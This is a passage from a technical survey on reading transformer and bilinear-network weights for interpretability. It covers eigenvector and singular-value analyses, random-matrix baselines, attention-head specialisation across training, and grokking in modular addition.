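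In deeper models, tokens do not supply the output directions for every layer. For a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on the MLPs' inputs and outputs and used their features. One output feature in the fourth layer is active on words like "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest interactions are between negation features and negative-sentiment features, while features of the same kind interact little, so the layer detects "not" together with "bad".

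This is the AND gate from the two-input example. The spectrum has two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66, and a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Together, the two eigenvectors predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or about 44% of the variance. The authors say they cherry-picked this circuit. Its interpretation also depends on the dictionary, since eigenvectors for "not plus bad" and "not minus bad" would be hard to recognise without knowing the features they combine.

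In three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. But the correlation depends heavily on how long the autoencoder was trained. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The transformer's weights were the same throughout, so a low correlation may reflect a poor dictionary.

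Applying the SVD to all the interaction matrices at once removes the need to specify output directions beforehand. On handwritten digits, the leading output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The researchers did not find this more interpretable than decomposing each digit separately.

### What one eigenvector can mix together

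Because each term squares a dot product, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its negative. One eigenvector for the digit 1 has strokes with one slant in its positive part and another slant in its negative part. An image with either slant activates the eigenvector, so it combines two patterns that one might prefer to list separately.

One eigenvector can also combine unrelated patterns with the same sign. If an input contains an amount a of one pattern and b of another, an eigenvector that combines them equally responds in proportion to (a + b)², or a² + b² + 2ab. Two separate detectors would give only a² + b². The extra 2ab is zero unless both patterns are present, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate patterns that rarely occur together. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem in language, where each text contains only a few of the possible words.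 They saw an example in the one-layer model, where the leading eigenvector for "swim" responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" begins "swimsuit".

The eigenvectors of one interaction matrix must be perpendicular even if the features are not, so a feature may be split among several of them. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that bilinear layers learn perpendicular components independently. However, its derivation assumes that the learned matrix already lines up with the target's components, so it explains how aligned components stay separate but not why they would align. It also doesn't cover features that overlap.

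### Deeper bilinear models

Decomposing a deep bilinear network one layer at a time quickly becomes impractical, because each eigenvector in one layer becomes an output direction for the previous layer. At width 300, a two-layer network has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per class, and a three-layer network has up to 27 million.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this by finding the important directions for the whole network together. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers, they removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. The directions they found were more concentrated than those from a separate SVD of each layer, with an effective dimension of 2 to 13 instead of 83 to 229. They describe their architecture as being as accurate as ordinary networks, but its accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage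 points below that of ReLU networks of the same depth.

Comparing weights can also reveal that a model has changed, even if no one has identified its features. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare bilinear models using a similarity score that depends only on the function their weights compute. They trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The score distinguished checkpoints from before and after this change better than comparing outputs on clean images did (a gap of 0.24 versus 0.09). It also worked on a two-layer attention-only language model in which they replaced softmax with products. They acknowledge that they tested detecting changes more thoroughly than identifying the parts responsible.

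Other follow-up work returns to activations. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) argues that methods based purely on rank can miss much of the structure, because a model's representations typically span every dimension. It proposes bilinear autoencoders, which learn quadratic features. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reads the geometry of such features from the autoencoder's weights, which belong to an auxiliary network fitted to data, not to the model under study.

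### Applying the method to ordinary transformers

Using bilinear MLPs in a new small transformer raises its loss only slightly. On TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues got a loss of 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated MLP common in large models. When they matched training time instead of the amount of data, the losses were almost the same. But a bilinear model may not have the same features as a ReLU model trained on the same text, even if their losses are similar.

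Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep a nonlinear activation function while preserving the eigenvectors. They decomposed the weights as if the activation function were absent, so the decomposition is no longer exact. On images, the most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear model. In a four-layer language model, their activation function gave a loss of 1.902, compared with 1.907 for the bilinear version, but they did not examine that model's eigenvectors.

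Fine-tuning can turn an existing model into a bilinear one. SwiGLU uses the function x · sigmoid(βx) with β = 1, and lowering β to 0 turns it into x/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In their earlier paper, fine-tuning on 105 million tokens gave a loss of 2.450, compared with 2.294 for a copy fine-tuned without the change. In the later one, the gap in loss was about 0.05 after 400 million tokens. They warn that the process may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, so the new model's eigenvectors may not describe the original. The method also needs a gated MLP, which Turner and colleagues' model lacks.

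An analyst can approximate a model's MLP instead of changing the model. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the quadratic function closest to a given MLP, assuming that the MLP's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. This function's interaction matrices have eigenvectors. For a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits, the quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. A linear approximation also identified directions that the classifier relies on. Removing four of these directions from the 784-dimensional images reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%.

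The 95% is less impressive than it seems, because a ReLU is close to quadratic on Gaussian inputs. If a neuron's input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best quadratic explains about 97% of the variance in its output. But if the neuron is active only when that input exceeds 2, which happens about 2% of the time, the best quadratic explains about 35%. Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. In transformers, the method would probably do worst on neurons that respond only to rare words or contexts.

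## Random baselines and causal tests for spectral patterns

Even a matrix of random numbers has a largest singular value, so a few directions that stand out in a head or an MLP may have nothing to do with training. To judge a spectrum, an analyst needs to compare it with the spectrum of an untrained matrix of the same shape. A clear difference from that baseline still doesn't show whether the model uses those directions.

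### Singular values of random matrices

Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. As the matrix grows, its singular values settle into a fixed distribution, the Marchenko-Pastur law. They lie between a = s(√n − √m) and b = s(√n + √m), and the density at a value ν in this range is

P(ν) = √((b² − ν²)(ν² − a²)) / (π m s² ν).

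In Turner and colleagues' model, each head's query matrix is 64 × 256. If its starting weights are random with standard deviation s, its singular values range from about 8s to 24s by the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the largest is about three times the smallest before any training. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but the range it gives is still a useful approximation at this size, where the largest singular value is typically 23.6s, give or take 0.4s.

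A random QK matrix is the product of two random matrices, so its singular values are more spread out than those of a single random matrix. For two independent random 64 × 256 matrices, the limiting law for products predicts that the largest non-zero singular value is about 4.8 times the smallest. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as work in progress, simulates random QK matrices with the dimensions of GPT-2 small and also finds singular values beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge. An analyst who applied the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes a single random matrix, to a QK matrix could therefore mistake random singular values for learned ones. Most GPT-2 heads look nearly random compared with the simulation, because their squared singular values are spread almost as evenly over the 64 available directions as those of the simulated matrices.

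Some matrices have an outlier even without training. Each row of a head's attention matrix on a text sums to one, so the matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2025) uses random matrix theory to derive a gap between the two largest singular values of this matrix. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2026) proves that the matrix's squared singular values deviate from the Marchenko-Pastur law, contrary to what earlier work assumed.

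Training can also change a spectrum for reasons unrelated to any particular feature. Weight decay penalises the squared entries of Q and K. For a given product QᵀK, the smallest possible penalty is twice the sum of the product's singular values. Weight decay therefore tends to shrink every singular value of the QK matrix, and those that contribute little to the task may shrink to almost nothing. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald study this effect in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) found a consistent bias in how spectra develop across tasks from image classification to language modelling, and weight decay strengthened this bias. Even for a single attention head, *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* describes the origin of isolated outliers as poorly understood and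 derives the spectrum exactly only for synthetic tasks.

### Direction and rotation in a random head

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(M − Mᵀ). For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) splits into a symmetric part with rows (3, 2) and (2, 5) and an antisymmetric part with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). The squared entries sum to 42 in the symmetric part and 8 in the antisymmetric part, which add up to 50, the sum for the original matrix. The norm of the antisymmetric part is therefore √(8/50) = 0.4 times the norm of M.

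The symmetric part of a QK matrix gives two stream vectors the same score whichever one attends to the other, while the antisymmetric part gives a score that changes sign when they swap roles. A head with a large antisymmetric part might therefore seem to have learned to attend in only one direction, such as from a name to its title.

The antisymmetric part of a random QK matrix has about 0.707 times the norm of the full matrix. Its squared norm is half of the full matrix's squared norm minus half of the sum of all products MᵢⱼMⱼᵢ. In a random matrix, these products are negative about as often as positive, so their sum is close to zero. The antisymmetric part therefore has about half of the squared norm, which is √½ ≈ 0.707 of the norm.

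This baseline works well for small heads because its accuracy depends on the width of the stream, not on the head's 32 or 64 dimensions. At width 256, the average is about 0.706, and random heads vary around it by only about 0.002.

Eigenvalues need a different baseline. The eigenvalues of a large square matrix of independent random entries (a Ginibre matrix) fill a disc around zero in the complex plane. A random QK matrix behaves similarly, because its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the small square matrix KQᵀ, whose entries are nearly independent when the stream is much wider than the head. Li measures how "rotational" a head is by dividing the sum of the absolute imaginary parts of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. If every angle in the disc is equally likely, this ratio is 2/π, or 0.637.

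Li's simulated baseline for heads with 64 dimensions is 0.608, lower than the limiting formula gives, probably because the matrices are small. A 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix has about seven purely real eigenvalues, which add nothing to the imaginary total. A 32 × 32 matrix has about five, a larger share, so its baseline should be lower still. For heads this small, simulating the baseline is safer than using the limiting formula and takes very little compute.

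Li's simulation keeps each head's singular values and randomises its singular vectors, much like Franco and colleagues' rotated control. By this test, 141 of GPT-2's 144 heads differ clearly from random in at least one of the two measures. The heads can look trained by these measures even though their singular values are nearly random, because singular values do not depend on how a matrix's input directions relate to its output directions.

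### Small singular values

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410m and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Marchenko-Pastur law. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the random range. The attention output matrices mostly stayed close to that range. Several MLP matrices had some singular values above it and others below it.

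A singular value can fall below the random range only if that range starts above zero. For a square matrix the range starts at zero, so a value near zero is unremarkable. But the first MLP matrix in Turner and colleagues' model is 1,024 × 256, and a random matrix of that shape has singular values between 16s and 48s, where s is the standard deviation of its entries. A value of 2s would mean that training had greatly reduced the matrix's effect along one direction.

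To test whether the unusual directions are related to the data, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. Its eigenvectors are the perpendicular axes along which the inputs vary independently. Singular vectors outside the random range overlapped with these axes much more than those inside it. For one MLP matrix in BERT, with 768 input dimensions, their cosines with these axes exceeded 0.5, whereas the best match for a random direction would be about 0.12.

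For each type of matrix in Pythia, they also set one tenth of the singular values to zero at a time, in order of size, and measured the damage. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle tenths. Keeping only the leading singular vectors of these matrices would therefore discard directions that the model relies on.

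Large activations along these directions could explain this, as well as the attention terms that Franco and colleagues measured in Pythia. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) attributes attention sinks, the positions where heads place excess attention, to signals along the smallest singular directions of the embedding and unembedding matrices.

In the Pythia layer that Staats and colleagues followed, the directions with large singular values overlapped with the data's axes after 1,000 updates, but those with small singular values did so only in the later stages of training. Removing BERT's smallest singular values after fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions sharply lowered its accuracy, while removing them before fine-tuning had little effect. The abstract of the published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth of singular values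 can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

This is good evidence about where a matrix stores information that the model needs, but it doesn't identify a feature. The covariance axes are perpendicular by construction, so they can blend overlapping features just as singular vectors can. The query and key results have another problem: the split of the QK product between the two matrices is arbitrary. A departure from randomness in the query matrix alone therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the product. The MLP results largely avoid this problem because neurons have fixed labels.

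### Removing the outliers

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for singular values above the Marchenko-Pastur range in the attention matrices of 11 pretrained models. When they set all 112,458 of these outliers to zero in Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell almost to chance on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

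For comparison, they removed randomly chosen singular values from below the threshold in LLaMA-2-7B, as many as the model had outliers. This lowered its accuracy from 45.8% to 32.9% on MMLU and from 76.0% to 71.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The outliers clearly matter more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because it involves two different models and matches the number of singular values instead of their size. In Mistral, the outliers account for between 44% and 88% of the sum of squared singular values, depending on the type of matrix. The values removed from LLaMA-2 accounted for roughly 7% to 11%. A better test would compare removing outliers with removing other singular values that have the same sum of squares, in the same model.

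The threshold is too low to separate learned from random structure. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value, using a formula they acknowledge is approximate. With the usual expression for the upper edge, about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers, accounting for about 72% of the total squared size. In the trained square matrices, the reported outliers make up 33% to 39% of the singular values and account for 79% to 94% of the squared size. Much of what the experiment removed would therefore also count as an outlier in an untrained matrix.

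The shape of a matrix also affects its outlier count. In LLaMA-3-8B, the average value matrix has 219 outliers and the average query matrix has 1,535. Dewage and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that learned structure is more diffuse in value matrices. But a value matrix has only 1,024 singular values, compared with 4,096 for a query matrix, and the same formula would give about 140 outliers for a random matrix of the value matrix's shape and 1,290 for one of the query matrix's shape. Key matrices are a fairer comparison because they have the same shape as value matrices. They average 341 outliers, so value matrices do look closer to random.

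Singular values that fall below the threshold, and so look random, can still be important. Setting 7,013 of them to zero in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%. Removing 47,676 from the output matrices lowered accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to which directions can be dropped, at least for value matrices.

A collapse to chance on every benchmark is also weak evidence about what the outliers represent. They might support many separate features or maintain something the model needs to process any text. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) examines how singular directions relate to a few tokens with unusually long vectors. If removing outliers disrupts such tokens, the whole model might fail even though no individual outlier encodes something like a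 fact about history. Mistral's scores fell to similar levels across all four MMLU subject groups, which fits a general breakdown better than the loss of particular knowledge.

### Previous-token heads in seven models

A spectral pattern may accompany a function, so that components with one tend to have the other. It may also predict the function before the model has acquired it, or be necessary for the model to perform it. Accompaniment is the easiest of these links to find and the least reliable. For example, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that models whose unembedding matrices spread their singular values over more directions usually perform better, but some of them perform poorly and some models with concentrated spectra perform well.

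In a single-author paper published in July 2026, Li tested all three kinds of link for the heads involved in induction. Li wrote down the main predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed.

Li expected the QK matrices of induction heads to have large antisymmetric parts, since these heads follow the order of the text. But across GPT-2's heads, the antisymmetric share had a correlation of −0.50 with induction behaviour and +0.47 with previous-token behaviour. Li suggests that the previous-token head deals with order, which leaves the induction head to match content with content. This is plausible but incomplete, because an induction head's QK matrix would be symmetric only if the model stored a token's identity and the identity of the token before it along similar directions.

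Li then removed each part from each GPT-2 head in turn. Summed over all heads, removing the symmetric parts raised the loss 6.7 times as much as removing the antisymmetric ones. On repeated sequences of random tokens, though, removing the antisymmetric part of one induction head raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads depended on that part, and a researcher who relied on the correlation of −0.50 would have looked for such heads in the wrong place.

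The clearest pattern concerns how models encode position. For each of seven models, Li found the five heads that attend most consistently to the previous token, then ranked them against the model's other heads by how rotational their eigenvalues are. A head with a percentile of 0.89 is more rotational than 89% of the heads in its model.

| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of the five heads |
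|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned position vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned position vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned position vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | penalty on distant tokens (ALiBi) | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, on 25% of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, on 25% of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, on all dimensions | 0.79 |

With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which works like matching content. ALiBi adds its distance penalty to the score separately, so the QK matrix needs no positional structure. The rotations in rotary embedding leave complex eigenvalues in the weights.

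The three rotary models all rank above the other four. If the labels were random, this would happen with probability 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible with seven models. The two Pythia models share an architecture and a training recipe, and counting them as one family raises the probability to 1/15, or 0.067. Only one model uses ALiBi, and only one uses rotary embedding on all its dimensions. Adding more model families would strengthen the result much more than adding heads from the same models.

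The percentiles are also misleading about what training did. In the rotary models, the previous-token heads have a rotational score of about 0.61, almost exactly the random baseline. Training mainly removed rotation from the other heads, whose median score fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, so the previous-token heads rank highly. Without the baseline, their high rank would suggest that training had added rotation to them.

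Li also tested whether the rotary models depend on the positional signal itself. Rotary embedding rotates a head's dimensions in pairs. Each pair's contribution to the attention score has a cosine part, which stays the same when the two positions are swapped, and a sine part, which changes sign. Li set the sine parts to zero in one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated random tokens. In all three models, the head where this raised the loss most was one of the two that attend most consistently to the previous token. In Pythia-410m, zeroing that head's sine parts raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24.

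This is strong evidence that those heads use the sine parts, but only indirect evidence about the eigenvalues, which come from the plain product QᵀK. That product includes only the cosine parts and any dimensions without rotary embedding. Controlling statistically for each head's use of rotary phase weakened the link between rotational eigenvalues and previous-token attention by 38% to 98%, or by 10% to 70% with a different estimator. The eigenvalues therefore seem to be partly a by-product of the positional signal.

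### Before and after the heads form

Li followed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 checkpoints each to check whether a pattern in a finished model might be an early sign of what a head will become. At the start, every head was at the random baseline, with a median rotational score of 0.61.

The average attention that the eventual main previous-token head gave to the previous token rose quickly, from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 by step 1,000. Over the same period, the head's percentile for the sine part of the rotary signal rose from 0.03–0.04 to 0.90–0.99. Someone using this percentile at step 512 to predict which head would specialise would have ranked this one near the bottom.

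Previous-token attention and the spectral pattern appeared in the same interval, so we can't tell from these checkpoints which came first. The pattern accompanies this attention in the finished model, but Li reports that in a planned test the spectrum could not identify the head before it formed. The contrast with the other heads widened later, as they lost their rotation over roughly the next hundredfold increase in training data.

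### Training with the pattern suppressed

Removing part of a trained head shows that the model depends on that part, but another model might have learned the same task without it. Li tested this with two-layer, attention-only transformers with a width of 128 and four heads of 32 dimensions per layer. Each training sequence used its own random rule for which token follows which, so the models couldn't memorise the rule and had to rely on induction. The next token followed the rule 90% of the time and was random otherwise.

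Some models were trained normally, and others with a penalty on either the antisymmetric part of their QK matrices or the sine part of their rotary signal. Each penalty nearly eliminated the part it targeted. The antisymmetric share fell to between 0.004 and 0.006, compared with a random baseline of about 0.70 at this width, and the sine share fell to 0.000.

Every model still learned the task. With learned position vectors, the unrestricted models needed 600 steps, while the models with symmetric QK matrices needed 1,740 on average. With rotary embedding, the unrestricted models needed 940 steps. Penalising the antisymmetric part multiplied this by about 1.7, and penalising the sine part multiplied it by about 1.4. Neither part is necessary for this task, although the models learned it faster when both were available.

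Li had not expected some of these results. The largest delay came from forcing symmetry on models with learned position vectors, even though the previous-token heads of large pretrained models with such vectors are fairly symmetric. Li suggests that the small models find an asymmetric solution first and that large models reach the symmetric one only after far more training.

With rotary embedding, the models with symmetric QK matrices still formed previous-token heads, and the sine parts of those heads remained intact. The models without sine parts formed them too, using a different dependence on distance that still peaked at the previous token. An analyst searching for one expected spectral pattern would have missed some of these heads, even though all the models learned the same task.

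Each version had only five training runs, but in three of the four planned comparisons, every run in the slower group took longer than every run in the faster group. It is less certain that the missing part caused the delays, because any additional penalty might slow training and none of the planned comparisons included a penalty on a property unrelated to the task.

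## How much training and how large a model a feature needs

An analyst may search a small model's weights for a feature, such as one that tracks open brackets, and find nothing. The feature may be absent, meaning this model would not learn it from this data however long it trained. It may be unformed, because training stopped too early. Or it may be unreadable, because the model has learned it in a form the analyst's method can't detect. Knowing which case applies helps the analyst decide whether more training or a better method could reveal the feature.

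### Absent, unformed and unreadable features

The quickest check is to run the model on text it never saw in training. If it closes brackets correctly, it must be tracking them somehow, and the analyst's method has probably missed the feature. If it fails, the analyst can train it for longer and save checkpoints along the way. If it still fails, the analyst can train a wider model on the same data.

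| Feature in the original model | Original model on new examples | After more training | Wider model, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | fails | fails | succeeds, if the data contain enough examples |
| Unformed | fails | succeeds | succeeds, often sooner |
| Unreadable | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The examples have to be new because a model can memorize the ones it trained on. Adhikari's models trained on all 60 possible sequences, which left no new ones to test. A model can also succeed in an unexpected way, as Li's two-layer models did when they learned induction without the usual spectral pattern. Success therefore shows that the model has some solution, but that solution may not use the feature the analyst expected. No finite training run can prove that a feature would never form.

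### Weights after the first steps

The weights contain some readable structure even at the beginning of training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive formulas for a transformer's early weights from statistics of its training text. Their model has attention layers but no MLPs and no embedding. Each token has its own dimension in the residual stream, so the rows and columns of the output, value and QK matrices correspond to tokens, and an analyst can read them without multiplying matrices together.

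Suppose all the weights start at zero, so that the model gives every token the same probability. The first step of gradient descent changes only the output matrix, because the other matrices can't affect the loss while the output matrix is zero. If the learning rate is η, the output matrix becomes ηB, where

Bᵢⱼ = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V.

P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is how often token j comes directly after it, and V is the vocabulary size. For example, if "red" makes up 0.1% of the text and "truck" follows it 5% of the time, the entry for the pair is about 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005. A token that is a tenth as common has entries a tenth as large.

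Im and colleagues call B the bigram mapping. They combine it with two other mappings. The context mapping Φ measures how often one token appears anywhere before another in the text, and the interchangeability mapping BᵀB is large for pairs of common tokens that follow the same words. In TinyStories, the bigram mapping links "red" with "truck" and "balloon", and the context mapping links "fish" with "pond" and "lake". The interchangeability mapping links "happy" with "sad", which have opposite meanings but appear in the same places.

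The value matrix starts to change at the second step, in proportion to ΦᵀBᵀ, and the QK matrix at the third. The QK matrix's formula uses all three mappings and gives high scores to earlier tokens that help predict what usually follows the current one. The formulas are the same for every layer, so finding the same structure in two layers of an early checkpoint is not evidence that the layers will end up with similar roles.

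Early weights also represent bigrams differently from finished ones. In the earlier "Barack" example, a fully trained model with no layers should give "Obama" and "Hussein" logits that differ by ln 9, however common "Barack" is. In the early weights, the entry for "Obama" is about nine times the entry for "Hussein", and both are proportional to the frequency of "Barack". The largest entries at this stage therefore mostly involve common words.

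### How long the formulas hold

The formulas keep only the leading terms of the gradients, which dominate while the weights are tiny. The theorem behind them covers very few training steps. For a model with L layers, sequences of length T and learning rate η, the limit is 1/η times the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L). Im and colleagues' test model has three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, so its limit is five steps. The guarantee is weak because even at the fifth step, the theorem's error bound for the QK matrix is more than 1,000 times the coefficient of the matrix's leading term.

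The trained weights match their formulas much more closely than the theorem guarantees. Im and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. The cosine similarity between each type of weight matrix and its formula never fell below 0.998. At ten times the learning rate, the similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

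By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly among 3,000 tokens, to 5.35. At that loss, the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 0.5%, so it was still a poor predictor. The cosines may also overstate the match for rare words, because they depend on products of entries, and in the bigram mapping a word ten times as common as another has about a hundred times the influence.

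Im and colleagues also removed the leading term from each matrix of the model with the higher learning rate. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than uniform guessing, and removing it from a single value matrix raised it to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from a QK matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012. The formula describes most of the QK matrix, and an analyst could read sensible associations from it. But the model hardly used these associations, so they were not yet features in the causal sense.

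They then compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs, several heads per layer and an ordinary embedding. They couldn't compare the weights directly, so they compared similarities between tokens, using single tokens as inputs and averaging each layer's heads. Early in training, the match was strong in every layer, except for attention in the first layer. Later the weights drifted away from the formulas, starting with the earlier layers. They looked at individual heads in three layers, and the heads in the middle layer diverged from one another soonest.

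### How heads become different from one another

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) followed this divergence in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. The model has about 3 million parameters, almost the same as Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, but it trained on about 5 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many. It learned bigrams first, then multigrams, which are common token sequences that may contain gaps. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads.

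Wang and colleagues measured the complexity of each head with a local learning coefficient. Let vol(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂(vol(t/2) / vol(t)), in the limit as t approaches zero.

If the loss rises as the square of a single weight w, the allowed range of w is proportional to √t. Halving t shrinks the range by a factor of √2, which gives a coefficient of ½. If the loss rises as w⁴, the coefficient is ¼. A weight that has no effect adds nothing, and neither do changes to the query and key matrices that cancel each other, so the coefficient doesn't depend on how training split the product between those two matrices.

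The refined versions in the paper's title vary only one head's weights, or measure the loss on a different kind of text. Wang and colleagues estimate them by sampling small changes to the weights and averaging the rise in loss, which requires running the model on data. The estimator assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. They can't guarantee that the values are accurate, but they are more confident in the heads' ranking.

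The curves for different heads were similar at first and then separated. When Wang and colleagues clustered the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour. The grouping was very consistent in the second layer but depended more on the clustering algorithm in the first. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams.

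Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text but different ones when the loss was measured on code. The head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. A weight-based label such as "induction head" would not have shown this difference.

Some features also disappeared during training. Around step 8,500, heads in both layers were independently memorising simple multigrams. By step 50,000, some first-layer heads had lost part of what they had memorised and were helping second-layer heads with more complex patterns. Wang and colleagues blocked the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to a second-layer head that specialised in matching brackets. The loss on nested brackets rose, but by the end of training the effect on simple brackets was small. A feature missing from the final weights may therefore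 have existed at an earlier checkpoint.

The weights give some support for this account, since K-composition between the two groups of heads rose at the same stage. But the scores only ranged from about 0.02 to 0.08, and random matrices in a 256-dimensional stream would score about 0.06, so the increase is more informative than the final level.

### Modular addition and delayed generalisation

The behavioural check can also fail while a feature is already forming. The standard example is addition modulo a prime number, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation layers to do this addition on some pairs of numbers, and tested it on the others. At first it got only the training pairs right, and much later it abruptly began to get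 the others right too. This delayed jump in performance is called grokking.

They worked out the algorithm from the weights. With the prime 113, the embedding places each number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, for a few different whole numbers k. The rest of the model combines the two angles using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The logit for each possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each frequency k. Every term is largest when c is the right answer.

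Several values of k are necessary because one circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. Adding k = 10 raises the right answer's score to 2, while no wrong answer scores above 1.85. The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is about 100 times larger because the two circles place different answers next to each other.

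A Fourier transform makes this structure easy to see in the embedding. With the tokens in numerical order, it measures how much of each row consists of waves with 1, 2, 3 or more cycles across the 113 numbers. In the trained embedding, a few of the 56 possible frequencies account for most of the variation, whereas in a random embedding each would account for about 1.8%.

Singular vectors can easily miss a feature made of clean waves, because the cosine and sine waves at each frequency are usually about equally strong. The SVD can then return irregular-looking mixtures of them, and of waves at any other frequencies with the same strength. The Fourier transform works only if the analyst knows which number each token stands for. Without that information, neither method would reveal the feature.

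### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. During memorisation, the model learned the training pairs individually. During circuit formation, it built the wave-based algorithm but still answered new pairs poorly. During cleanup, it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new pairs suddenly improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, explains that leftover memorisation acts as noise, hiding the general algorithm until cleanup.

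Nanda and colleagues used two altered versions of the loss to detect the algorithm before it affected test performance. The restricted loss keeps only the frequencies that the finished model uses, which removes most of the memorised noise. It fell well before the ordinary loss on new pairs did. The excluded loss removes those frequencies to measure how well the model does without them. It rose on the training pairs as the model came to depend on those frequencies.

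The waves become visible in the weights before the model generalises, but they stand out most clearly during cleanup, when the memorised part shrinks and the embedding becomes more concentrated in a few frequencies. Weight decay favours the wave-based solution because it needs smaller weights than memorising does. A checkpoint from the middle of training has a cluttered spectrum and fails on new examples, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing general.

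The two altered losses are good evidence about how this model developed, but they are less useful for predicting what a model will learn. Computing them requires knowing the frequencies that the finished model uses, and a researcher can identify those with confidence only after training.

Later work showed that models with wave-based embeddings, which place numbers on circles, can use different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm above "clock" and found that some models use another, which they call "pizza". Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies halfway between the points, at a distance of |cos(πk(a − b)/113)| from the centre, so the strength of the answer depends on the difference between the numbers. They also found that one model can contain several algorithms in parallel. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary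 Transformers* (2024) summarises their results.

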